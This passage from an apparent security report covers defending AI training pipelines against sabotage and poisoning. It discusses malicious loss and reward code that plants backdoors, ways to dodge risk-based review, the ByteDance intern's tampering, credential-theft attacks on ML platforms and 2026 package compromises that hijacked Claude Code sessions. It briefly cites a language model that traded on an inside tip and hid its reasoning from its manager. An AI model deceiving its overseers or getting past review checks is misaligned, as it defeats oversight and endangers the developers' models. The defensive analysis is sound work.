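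Later proposals cover more of the code but examine it less closely. Stokes and colleagues propose signing hashes of source code, packages and containers. Checking these hashes would reveal an intruder's edit to the loss function on the training cluster, but not a malicious change that the library's maintainers had accepted before signing the release.

Cesarano and Monperrus counted about 392 million lines of code to protect across the 48 projects they studied and all their dependencies. They also observe that a checkpoint's hash does not show which procedure produced the checkpoint. If a team finds a malicious loss function in its repository, it can't tell from the weights alone which of its models were trained with it. To find out, the team needs a reliable record of the code version used in every run.

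### What to look for in a change to training code

Reviewers are the main defence against a malicious change submitted through the normal process. They need to ask some questions that rarely arise with other software, because harmful training code can run without errors.

A reviewer should count how many times a loss function runs the model on each batch. Some legitimate methods need more than one pass, but the author should be able to explain why. Code that edits inputs or labels does not belong in a loss function, and a branch that runs only when the loss reaches some value needs an explanation. In reinforcement learning, reviewers should check the reward code that scores the model's answers just as carefully. One extra condition that raises the score of answers containing a certain phrase could train a backdoor without any poisoned data. A reviewer can look for fixed phrases and special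 cases in the reward code, and test whether changing only an irrelevant detail in an answer changes its score.

A data loader can alter examples after the dataset has passed its hash check, so any rule that treats examples differently because of their content is suspicious. The team can also save some batches just before they reach the model and compare them with the frozen dataset.

Configuration files are easy to skim because they are short and dull, but they determine which files a training run reads and how often it samples each source. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that changing a routing rule or a retry policy can alter a training dataset without any change to the sources or the training code. Even an ordinary setting can help an attacker, as a higher learning rate did in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks.

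The random seed, usually a single number in the configuration, determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Someone who can try many seeds in private can pick one that gives an order that suits them. The seed should therefore be part of the reviewed configuration, and even a harmless-looking change to it should come with a reason. A fixed seed also lets a colleague rerun the first few hundred steps and check that the losses roughly agree.

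Code that loads checkpoints should verify each file's hash or signature before opening it and refuse formats that can run code. It should also stop if the weights don't fit the expected model. Some libraries have an option to skip the parts that don't match, and a reviewer should question any code that uses it.

This covers only code the team reviews. The same malicious lines could arrive in an update to an outside package, the route attackers used with LiteLLM in 2026.

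### How closely people review code

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites two findings about code review. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that reviewers' main difficulty is understanding the change they are reviewing. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) found that participation in review predicted how many defects appeared after release. These results support review as a way to catch honest mistakes. A planted flaw is probably harder to find because its author has tried to make it look routine.

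Measuring how many planted flaws reviewers catch requires planting known flaws and counting how many they find. Chan and colleagues, whose work Bodkin and colleagues discuss, propose a similar test in which an AI company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's experiments and checks whether its usual oversight detects the sabotage. The proposal emphasizes automated oversight, but the same exercise could test whether human reviewers catch a malicious loss function. The recent field studies of code review count reviews, comments and reversals, which can show how much attention a change receives but can't provide a detection rate.

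Bodkin and colleagues analysed public code from 224 organisations with notable AI projects, covering 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. A pull request is a set of one or more changes that a developer submits for approval. Where the researchers detected no use of AI, someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of the accepted requests, the same share as in early 2024. The median review rate was 8.1 percentage points lower for requests with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it.

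Accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 accepted requests in a quarter received much less review. Their review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. There were only 42 such accounts, but an attacker who took over one could submit code that a person would probably never look at.

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for requests with detectable AI use and to 46% for the rest. This suggests that reviewers were reading less closely, though it could also mean that the added lines were simpler.

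*On Autopilot?* (2026) found even less review in a different sample of open-source projects, where most AI-assisted pull requests were closed without explicit review. AI-assisted changes from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This is backwards for security, because maintainers know least about outside contributors.

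Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. In randomised experiments that Bodkin and colleagues describe, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI help became worse at reading and debugging code and were not significantly faster on average.

### When AI writes most of the code

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an account of how far it has automated its own work. Fortune (2026) reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

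These figures matter for review because requiring two people to see every change used to guarantee that both the author and the reviewer had read it. If the author has only skimmed the model's output, the reviewer may be the first person to read it. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Anthropic's figures do not show that the code is bad or goes unreviewed. The company judged Claude's code to be roughly as good as its engineers' by mid-2026. It also concedes that the eightfold increase overstates the gain in productivity. The 80% covers the whole codebase, so the share for loss functions or data loaders could be quite different.

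*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured code review at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they got accepted within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and the company took no part in the analysis.

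By the end of the study, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Because volume had also tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all requests, so the typical reviewer was giving about twice as many of them. AI review spread from about 19% of requests to 84%.

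The share of changes that developers reversed stayed flat, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but they say that their measures miss some defects and long-term maintenance problems. The measures would also miss a well-made backdoor, because developers reverse a change when something has visibly broken, and such a backdoor breaks nothing. As far as the study describes it, the company did not train large models, so the figures show how an organisation copes with a large volume of new code but offer little evidence about training code in particular.

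### What automated review adds

An AI reviewer can read every code change, including those no person has time to read. Anthropic tested one on the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website, and The Decoder reports that it would have caught about a third of them before release. That is a useful gain, because all of those bugs had passed the checks used at the time. But the bugs were accidental, so the test does not show how well the reviewer would handle code from an author trying to deceive it.

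The team behind Claude Code has since reorganised its work around automated review. Its aim, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026), is to minimise human review time without raising reversals or incidents. @IT's Japanese summary of the post, *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, describes the process in detail. Several AI agents look for bugs in each change, other agents vote on the findings, and a separate automated review covers security. Any unresolved finding blocks the change. A classifier then rates the risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval, medium-risk changes need one and high-risk changes need two.

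Between June and September 2026, the number of accepted pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. So by the company's own account, the system works for an ordinary product, where mistakes show up quickly and the team can undo them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, far more than a person would do.

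Using the same approach for training code would be risky. A team that cut human review until reversals started to rise would get no warning about a backdoor, and the model might be in use before anyone found it. The risk classifier would also become a target, because an attacker who could make a change look minor would avoid human review. It would be safer to decide in advance which files are high-risk. Loss functions, data loaders, reward code, checkpoint loading and training configuration are a small part of most codebases, so a team could require people to read every change to them while machines reviewed much of the rest.

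Requiring approval doesn't ensure that the approver understands the change. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test this. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a change to the training recipe, and ask the people responsible to explain its design and behaviour without AI help. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work.

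Such an audit could expose malicious code that an AI agent wrote or an outsider inserted, since nobody on the team could explain why the loss function ran the model twice. It would be less effective against an insider who wrote the code and could explain it plausibly. It also would not help if the insider could start a training run from unreviewed code.

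## The ByteDance intern and control over who can change a training run

Code review protects a training run only if the run uses the reviewed code. Anyone who can log in to a training machine may be able to edit its files without review. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with model training, and former colleagues say he edited files this way. He has admitted stopping another intern's jobs but disputes much of the rest.

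### What the company said and what others alleged

Anonymous posts on Chinese social media made the case public in October 2024. They alleged that an intern, unhappy with how his team shared its computing resources, had disrupted training on more than 8,000 H100 chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. In *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*, Yicai relayed another rumour that he had used malware connected with Hugging Face to insert broken code. The evidence was poor. A recording about the upload of malicious code circulated online, but a GitHub repository calling it a fake appeared the same day, according to *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* on the site it-daily.

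ByteDance responded on 19 October, confirming that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The intern had worked on its advertising technology team. The company denied that he had affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models. It called the claims about chips and losses exaggerated but gave no figures of its own.

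In an internal notice on 5 November, ByteDance accused the intern of writing and altering code in June and July 2024 to attack a research project's training jobs because he was dissatisfied with how the team allocated resources, the news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports. ByteDance then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). An unnamed source quoted in Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* said the company sued because he kept denying any wrongdoing.

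The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology. Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that he also forfeited his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). He says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some legal costs, so the two penalties may overlap. ByteDance's appeal was still pending on 13 October 2026, when 凤凰网科技 published a comparison of the two sides' accounts.

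In a podcast that month, the former intern said another intern had been stopping colleagues' programs and the team's leader had not dealt with it. He said he responded by entering that intern's programs and stalling or stopping them, using code he had asked GPT to write. 字母榜 (2026) quotes him as saying he did this about five times in roughly ten days.

Former colleagues replied with a long document describing a much larger campaign that ran from March 2024 until its discovery on 30 July. It names three people who vouch for its contents. 凤凰网科技 checked their public profiles and found two were joint first authors on one of the affected projects. This suggests they were in a position to know, but it doesn't confirm each claim. 快科技 (2026) cautions that the allegations come from one side and that settling them would take the original evidence and a court's judgment.

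Chinese media call the case "poisoning", a word the intern rejects. If he only stopped jobs, it was ordinary sabotage. His colleagues' version includes altered weights and library code, which would be model poisoning and code poisoning, but neither side describes a backdoor.

### Why the cause was hard to find

According to the colleagues, the trouble began with LlamaGen, an image-generation research project that used no more than 100 processors. Training kept stalling until the project's author downloaded a fresh copy of the pre-trained language model flan-t5-xxl from Hugging Face. The team later concluded that someone had altered the copy in a shared directory.

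From April, ByteDance moved computing resources to Goku, a video-generation project, and the problems appeared there too. The loss would suddenly jump, or a run would quit without explanation. The same code sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns looking for the fault.

Large training runs often fail without anyone tampering with them. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists processor errors, invalid numbers and hung jobs among the common failures on big clusters. When problems appear on only a few machines, a team will naturally suspect the hardware first.

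On 30 July, a team member happened to notice strange edits on one machine to PyTorch, the library that ran the training, including to its data loader. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had logged in. The next day, the team found code in the intern's personal directory that appeared designed to disrupt training. The colleagues say he had been attending their debugging meetings all along.

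### Which controls would have made a difference

On a small research team, one person often writes the code, decides it is ready and starts the run. A team can separate these roles by having an engineer propose a change, someone else approve it, and an automated launch service start the run from the approved version. This separation alone would not have prevented the reported sabotage, which affected other people's runs and did not require the intern to launch anything. To block the edits to PyTorch, the launch service would also have had to install the approved software on every machine and make it read-only.

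Least privilege would probably have prevented most of the sabotage in both accounts. An intern needs to stop his own jobs, log in to the machines that run them and read shared weights, but he doesn't need to stop a colleague's job or overwrite weights that several projects use. The colleagues allege that his scripts used administrator rights to replace library files. An administrator can override read-only settings, so those settings offer little protection if everyone on the team has such rights. Researchers often want administrator rights so they can install packages, but a developer can let each person do that in a private container instead.

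The former intern says the colleague he targeted had administrator rights too, which suggests a second problem with privileges. Scheduling software that enforced each person's share of the processors would have settled their dispute without either of them interfering with the other's jobs.

Temporary access would only have limited the damage. The intern was a current member of the team, so an end date on his account would not have stopped him. A stricter system would grant access to a colleague's machine for a few hours at a time and record the reason. He could still have lied, but he would have had to ask every time, and the requests might have attracted attention.

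In another Beijing case, expiring an engineer's access would have prevented the damage. *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes an engineer whose department moved its files to a new cluster in the summer of 2024. The company told staff that the department would lose the right to use the old cluster, but it didn't disable their logins. On 3 September he logged in with his old password and used full administrator rights to start deleting another department's files. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted space to run an outside associate's model on the company's machines. The command ran for 17 hours and deleted 89 terabytes of training data and models before maintenance staff noticed. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court upheld the sentence on 26 June 2026, according to 长江云新闻's *一条代码17小时删掉公司89TB的AI模型及训练数据* (2026).

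Under two-person control, a sensitive change takes effect only after a second authorized person approves it. If ByteDance's storage system had enforced this for shared weights, no one could have replaced them alone. The rule would have helped less against someone stopping jobs, because staff must be able to stop a faulty job quickly. It also fails if the two people collude.

Software has to enforce the rule, as an incident at xAI shows. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a political topic in unrelated conversations on X. The company said that someone had circumvented its review process and made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's message. It promised further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. The change affected a deployed product and not the model's weights, but training can have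 the same weakness if engineers are able to skip review by writing directly to the production system.

ByteDance said the intern's actions did not reach its large language models. Isolated clusters could explain this, although the company did not say whether its clusters were isolated. Isolation would have confined the sabotage to the research cluster but would not have protected the projects on it. Protecting those would have required separating projects within the cluster, so that a member of one could not log in to another's machines.

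Protected checkpoints would have limited the loss. The storage system lets a run add new checkpoints but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones for a set period, so a team that discovers sabotage can return to a checkpoint from before it began. This protection would also stop the insider in the Coalition for Secure AI's example, who alters a recent checkpoint and forces a restart. But if malicious code has disrupted training for a month, the protected checkpoints from that month contain its effects.

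The same protection should cover downloaded pre-trained weights. If LlamaGen's code had compared the shared copy of flan-t5-xxl with a hash recorded at download, the check would have exposed the alteration the next time someone loaded the file. The project's author got the same benefit by accident when he downloaded a fresh copy.

Logs could have exposed the sabotage, and login records eventually helped the team identify a suspect. Files on the affected machines were less reliable evidence because, according to 快科技, the colleagues say the scripts restored the altered files' original dates and permissions to make the problems look like random faults. Anyone with full control of a machine can rewrite the records it holds, so each machine should immediately send its log entries to a separate system where the people whose actions are logged cannot edit or delete them.

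Somebody also has to look at the logs. The colleagues date the first problems to March, but the login records became important only after a chance discovery at the end of July. An automatic daily check of each machine's software against the approved version would probably have found the edited library much sooner, provided it compared hashes and ignored file dates.

### What IBM's testers did with stolen credentials

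The ByteDance intern already had an account, but an outsider has to steal one. IBM's X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to attack their own systems, has examined how much damage a stolen account can do to training infrastructure. Hawkins describes seven attacks in *Becoming the trainer* that he and his colleagues have used in work for clients. He doesn't say how often they succeeded, so the attacks show what is possible but not how common the weaknesses are.

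The team examined four parts of the infrastructure:

- Jupyter notebooks, the interactive documents in which data scientists write and run code.
- Rented cloud machines that do the training.
- Storage for the resulting model files.
- Model registries.

The products were Microsoft's Azure ML, Amazon's SageMaker and MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking experiments and models.

| Stolen credential | What it allowed |
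|---|---|
| A data scientist's Azure ML login | Reading a notebook that contained the MLflow password in plain text, then copying models from the MLflow registry |
| An access token for the code repository, left on an internal file share | Changing a project file that a SageMaker training machine later ran, which gave the testers control of the machine |
| An Amazon key with full rights over SageMaker, left in a public GitHub account | Adding a start-up script to a notebook machine and taking full control of it |
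| An Amazon key with read-only access to SageMaker and file storage | Finding and copying models |
| An Amazon key that could read SageMaker and write to file storage | Replacing a model file with one that ran the testers' code when it was loaded |
| A data scientist's Azure access token, obtained by phishing | Replacing a model file in Azure ML and taking control of the machine that served the model |

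In several of these attacks, one credential led to others. A notebook contained a password for MLflow, and training machines often hold passwords for data stores and registries in their settings. An account that looks harmless may therefore give an attacker access to far more than its own permissions suggest.

The attack through the code repository worked because training systems commonly fetch the latest code and run it automatically. If the repository had required a second person to approve every change, the stolen token would not have been enough. The fifth attack in the table shows that administrators cannot protect a model by restricting the registry alone. The stolen key did not allow changes in SageMaker, but it did allow writes to the separate storage that held the model files.

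Hawkins calls replacing these files "model poisoning," although the testers did not train a backdoor into the weights. They used pickle files, which can run code when a program opens them. A later section covers this format.

He mainly recommends that companies treat people who work on training like database administrators, whose access is highly sensitive. They should have separate accounts for training systems, access tokens that expire, and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Notebooks should run without administrator rights and fetch passwords from a secure store, so that nobody has to type them into the code. He also advises companies to shut down unused machines, restrict access to the storage behind the registry, and check model files for tampering.

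Hawkins also wrote searches for the cloud providers' logs. One flags any account that lists the available models, downloads one and uploads a replacement, all within 24 hours. It caught his own test attack, but a patient attacker could evade it by spreading the steps over several days, and a data scientist making a legitimate update might trigger it. For MLflow, he tells administrators to switch on detailed logging when they start the server and to send the logs to a central system.

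These defences would help most against outsiders. The ByteDance intern would have passed multi-factor authentication, since the account was his own. Limits on what each account can change, and checks on the files, apply to insiders as well as outsiders.

### AI agents with write access

An AI agent that edits training code or starts experiments needs credentials, just as an employee does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The ratings don't show which files Claude can change, but an agent can't do much of this work without write access to some code and experiments.

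Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, argue that organisations should manage such systems partly as they manage trusted staff. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and apply the same definition to AI. Their evidence that AI systems already act as insiders is thin. In one of their examples, a language model traded on an inside tip and hid its reasons from its manager, but they think this need not involve any intention to deceive. Intention hardly matters for access control, because an agent that deletes a dataset after misunderstanding an instruction does as much damage as one that deletes it deliberately. Martin and Mercer also warn that outsiders may subvert an AI system with hidden prompts or poisoned data, and in that case the attacker gains whatever access the agent has.

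If an agent runs under an engineer's account, it can do everything the engineer can do, and no one can tell from the logs which of them made a change. The agent should have its own identity, with write access only to the files its task requires and a credential that expires when the task ends. It should not be able to approve its own changes or edit the logs of its actions. A second agent built on the same model is a poor substitute for a human reviewer, since both agents may make the same mistake or obey the same planted instruction. The storage system should also keep deleted files for a while, because an agent can issue a destructive command at any hour, and the deletion in Beijing ran for 17 hours before anyone noticed.

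### What tight access costs researchers

Every approval takes time, and research involves many small changes. Someone who tries 20 versions of a loss function in a day and waits half an hour for each approval will spend ten hours waiting. Some of Hawkins's recommendations also hinder legitimate work. For example, a limit on how long notebook code can run will stop a long experiment as well as an intruder's program. Strict access controls can also slow the search for a fault, because engineers chasing a problem like Goku's need to inspect many machines and may not know in advance which ones. If getting permission takes too long, people may start sharing passwords, which makes the login records useless.

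A developer can reduce these burdens by matching the controls to what a run could damage. Researchers could experiment freely with a small allocation of processors, as long as their code could not write to shared weights or other people's machines. A run would need approval if it used a large part of the cluster or might produce a model for release. But LlamaGen was a small research project, so this scheme might have put it in the least protected group. Rules that keep people out of each other's files and jobs should therefore apply even to the smallest experiments. These rules would rarely hinder researchers, because few people need to change a colleague's training run without asking.

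## Trivy, LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning: compromised software packages in 2026

Code in an outside software package runs with the access of whoever installs it, so an attacker who compromises the package doesn't need an account on the victim's systems, as the ByteDance intern did. In the spring of 2026, attackers planted credential-stealing code in a series of widely used packages, and in at least one case they used what they had stolen from one project to attack the next. Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* lists seven compromises between 19 March and 30 April. The three that matter most for machine learning affected Trivy, which checks software for known vulnerabilities; LiteLLM, which lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface; and PyTorch Lightning, which runs training itself.

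An attacker had already reached users of the training library PyTorch in December 2022. Its nightly builds (test versions released every day) needed torchtriton, a package the PyTorch team kept on its own server. The attacker put a package with the same name on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python software, and the standard installer, pip, preferred the public copy. Anyone who used pip to install a nightly build for Linux between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's version, which collected files from the machine, including the keys used to log in to other machines, and sent them out. The PyTorch team then renamed its package and reserved the old name on PyPI.

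### How Trivy's maintainers lost control of its releases

Trivy usually runs inside a CI/CD system, where it checks software before release. Its maintainer, the security company Aqua Security, reconstructed the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, attackers exploited a misconfigured automated workflow in Trivy's GitHub account and stole a privileged access token. The team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some.

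Trivy's team also didn't cancel the old credentials all at once. The replacement took a few days, according to the copy of Trivy's advisory in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, and an attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to copy the new secrets as the team created them. Canceling every old credential before issuing new ones would have been safer, even though Trivy's automated releases would have stopped in the meantime.

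Many teams run Trivy through a GitHub Action, a ready-made build step. They choose a version with a tag, a label such as a version number, which whoever controls the project can move to different code. On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers used the access they had kept to move 76 of the 77 tags on Trivy's main action and all seven on a related one. Builds that used those tags began to run malicious code, even though nobody had changed the build files. The attackers also made Trivy's release system publish a malicious new version of the program, 0.69.4.

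To hide the switch, the attackers created a false commit (a recorded set of changes) for each tag, with the author, dates and description of the original. Roughly the first half of the 204-line malicious script collected credentials, and the second half ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. On GitHub's own build machines, the script searched the memory of the process that held the build's secrets. The forgeries had flaws. The false commits lacked the originals' GitHub signatures, and one dated 2021 was built on a commit from March 2026.

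Aqua Security says it contained the attack at 20:38 UTC that evening, but it also says the main action could still deliver malicious code until 05:40 the next morning, about 12 hours after the first tag moved. On 22 March, the attackers regained access and published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a registry for container images. According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), Docker users were exposed for more than three days, from 19 March to the early hours of 23 March.

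### From a security scan to LiteLLM's publishing token

LiteLLM's build system ran one of the compromised copies of Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, blame three weaknesses in that system. The build installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it got whichever was current. All the build steps shared one environment. That environment held permanent passwords for publishing LiteLLM, including the one for PyPI, so every step could read them, even the Trivy scan, which didn't need them.

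Dholakia and Jaff describe this as their current understanding, pending an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the stolen token to Trivy, and Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the two attacks to the same campaign.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and 1.82.8 soon after. They bypassed the project's build system, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that no malicious code had entered the project's repository. Code review therefore could not have caught the attack. The malware looked for cloud keys, login keys, database passwords and anything in the environment settings, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

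In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs LiteLLM's server. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python processes every time it starts, so any Python program on the machine would launch the malware, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

This extra reach exposed the attack. The malware kept starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, probably because each copy was a Python program and ran the same file again. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools, was the first to report the malware to PyPI. According to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), by 13:03 UTC the project owner's account had closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of automated accounts were flooding the discussion with spam.

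According to LiteLLM's notice, the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry, and the download count also supports it. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions and estimates that LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would be only 68,000 installations across all versions in 40 minutes, but about 258,000 in 152 minutes. The 119,000 downloads would be 46% of the larger total, in line with PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations simply take the newest version. The download count does not show how many victims there were, because one company's build system may download the same package hundreds of times a day.

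LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its recipe listed exact versions of the packages inside it.

### Mercor and the number of victims

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write and grade training examples for AI companies. At the end of March, it confirmed a security incident and described itself as one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM compromise. Separately, an extortion group using the name Lapsus$ claimed to have taken Mercor's data. Mercor's statement supports the link to LiteLLM, but the only source for what was taken, and how much, is the group, which has a reason to exaggerate because it wants a ransom.

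CloudSEK, a threat-intelligence company, estimated in a report that more than 2,100 organisations were exposed. Neither LiteLLM nor PyPI has published a count of organisations. An organisation can be exposed without losing anything, so neither CloudSEK's estimate nor Mercor's "thousands" should be read as a count of confirmed thefts.

Mercor's case matters to model developers because a data supplier holds material from several of them. The tasks a laboratory orders reveal which skills it is trying to teach its next model, and the supplier also keeps personal records on the people who do the work, so a breach can expose both. If stolen keys also allow writing, a thief could change training examples before delivery, and a hash that the laboratory records on arrival would not reveal the change because it would be computed from the altered file. The thief might not need to change many examples,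 since Souly and colleagues planted backdoors during fine-tuning with fewer than a hundred.

A developer can ask the supplier to hash each batch as soon as the workers finish it and store the hashes on a separate system. The developer's own staff can also recheck a random sample, though a sample will usually miss a few dozen bad examples among tens of thousands. The supplier should deliver files to an isolated area and have no standing login to the developer's systems, so that a break-in at the supplier doesn't spread to the developer.

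### Lightning: malware inside a training library

PyTorch Lightning handles the routine parts of a training program, such as running the loop, spreading the work over several processors and saving checkpoints. On 30 April 2026, attackers published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of its main package, lightning, which people download more than 11 million times a month.

When a program imports a Python package, Python first runs the package's `__init__.py` file. The attackers added 19 lines near the top of this file in PyTorch Lightning. These lines started a hidden program in the background and discarded its output, and the rest of the library then loaded as usual. The hidden program downloaded Bun, a legitimate tool for running JavaScript, and used it to run a large, deliberately unreadable script that stole credentials. The line `import lightning` was therefore enough to run the malware, even if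 the user never started a training run or called a function in the library. A job on many processors normally starts a separate Python process for each one, and every process that imported the library would have launched the malware.

Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026) states that installing the package was enough to start the malware, but it also describes the malware as starting on import, as the other analyses do. The difference matters because some companies check new packages by installing them in a sandbox, a sealed environment with little network access, and watching for suspicious behaviour. SafeDep's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised* points out that this check would have revealed nothing, since the malware started only when the real program ran, with access to all the secrets that program had loaded.

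The script searched more than 80 places where developers keep credentials and tried to read secrets stored with the three largest cloud providers. If it found a GitHub token with write access, it added files to as many as 50 branches of each repository. One file made Claude Code run the malware at the start of every session in that repository, and another did the same for the editor Visual Studio Code. The commits carried the author name "claude". In a team whose AI agents commit code all day, few people would examine these commits closely, which is another reason to give each agent its own verifiable identity.

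The malware could also insert itself into any JavaScript package that a stolen token could publish. VPNCentral's *PyTorch Lightning and Intercom packages hit by credential-stealing supply chain attack*, citing the security company Socket, reports that Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, traced the compromise of its own packages to a developer's machine. The machine had pyannote-audio, a speech-processing library, which had installed Lightning as a dependency.

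Lightning's maintainers have not announced how the attackers gained access. Costa's comparison of the files suggests that the attackers held valid publishing credentials and bypassed the build system, as in LiteLLM's case. GitHub had no matching release for either version. The attackers built the files with Python 3.14.3, while the previous genuine release came from a machine with 3.9.25. The project's build system also publishes three related packages within seconds of each other, but only one received the new versions. The project published with a permanent token, which may have covered only that package. The evidence does not show whether the attackers stole the token, took over a maintainer's account or broke into a maintainer's computer.

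The attackers may also have controlled part of the project's GitHub presence. When an outside researcher opened a second warning on GitHub, an account belonging to the project closed it within about a minute and replied with a joke image. Much the same thing happened to the LiteLLM warning, so silence or a dismissal on a project's own page is poor evidence that a release is safe.

Reports disagree about how long the two versions were available. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), last updated on 12 May, names both versions and confirms the quarantine but doesn't say when they were uploaded or removed. The figure of 42 minutes comes from The Hacker News, a security news site on which Machine Herald (2026) bases its account. Costa writes only that PyPI acted within hours. Reports also differ on the interval between the two uploads. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised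 With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* gives it as 13 minutes and Costa as roughly an hour. If Costa is right, the first version must have been available for longer than 42 minutes.

A malicious version can survive in a local cache or container image long after PyPI has removed it, so a team has to search its machines for the two version numbers regardless of how long those versions were available.

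### Stolen credentials and no reported poisoning

The reports on Trivy, LiteLLM and Lightning describe stolen credentials and, after the Lightning attack, malicious files added to code repositories and packages. Those files were meant to steal more credentials and spread the malware. None of the reports describes altered training data, altered weights or a backdoored model, and the analysts who examined the scripts do not mention any code aimed at datasets or checkpoints.

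Nobody may have checked for altered datasets or checkpoints. The instructions to affected users cover replacing credentials, searching for planted files and rebuilding machines, but not comparing datasets or checkpoints with earlier hashes. On a training machine, the Lightning malware would have run with the same access as the training program, which can normally write checkpoints. The stolen keys matter more than the malware itself. IBM's testers replaced a model file using a single key that could write to storage, and someone who bought such a key from these attackers could do the same months later. A team that ran either version of Lightning should therefore check its stored checkpoints and datasets against any hashes recorded before 30 April.

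### The second LiteLLM compromise

In October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again, this time using stolen tokens to push and approve changes to the project's code.

Two-person control assumes that the author and the approver are different people, but the software can check only for two accounts or two tokens. An attacker who holds both can satisfy the rule alone. Most of LiteLLM's improvements after March protected the route from its repository to PyPI. They offer little protection against a malicious change that arrives with an approval, because the build system would treat it like any other change.

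A project can make approval harder to steal by requiring a person to log in and touch a hardware security key, instead of accepting a token. A thief who copies a token from a build machine doesn't get the physical key. Malware on a maintainer's own computer could still wait until he logs in and then use his session, so the project could also require a fresh touch of the key for each approval and notify every maintainer before a release.

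### Which controls would have stopped which attack

The table covers the 2022 attack and those of March and April 2026.

| Control | Would have stopped | Would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Exact package versions with hashes | The malicious LiteLLM and Lightning versions; the false torchtriton | The moved Trivy tags |
| Build actions pinned to commits | The moved Trivy tags | Malicious packages from PyPI |
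| A three-day wait before installing new releases | LiteLLM, Lightning and Trivy 0.69.4 | The moved Trivy tags; torchtriton after its third day |
| A private mirror with approved packages only | LiteLLM, Lightning and torchtriton | Build actions fetched directly from GitHub |
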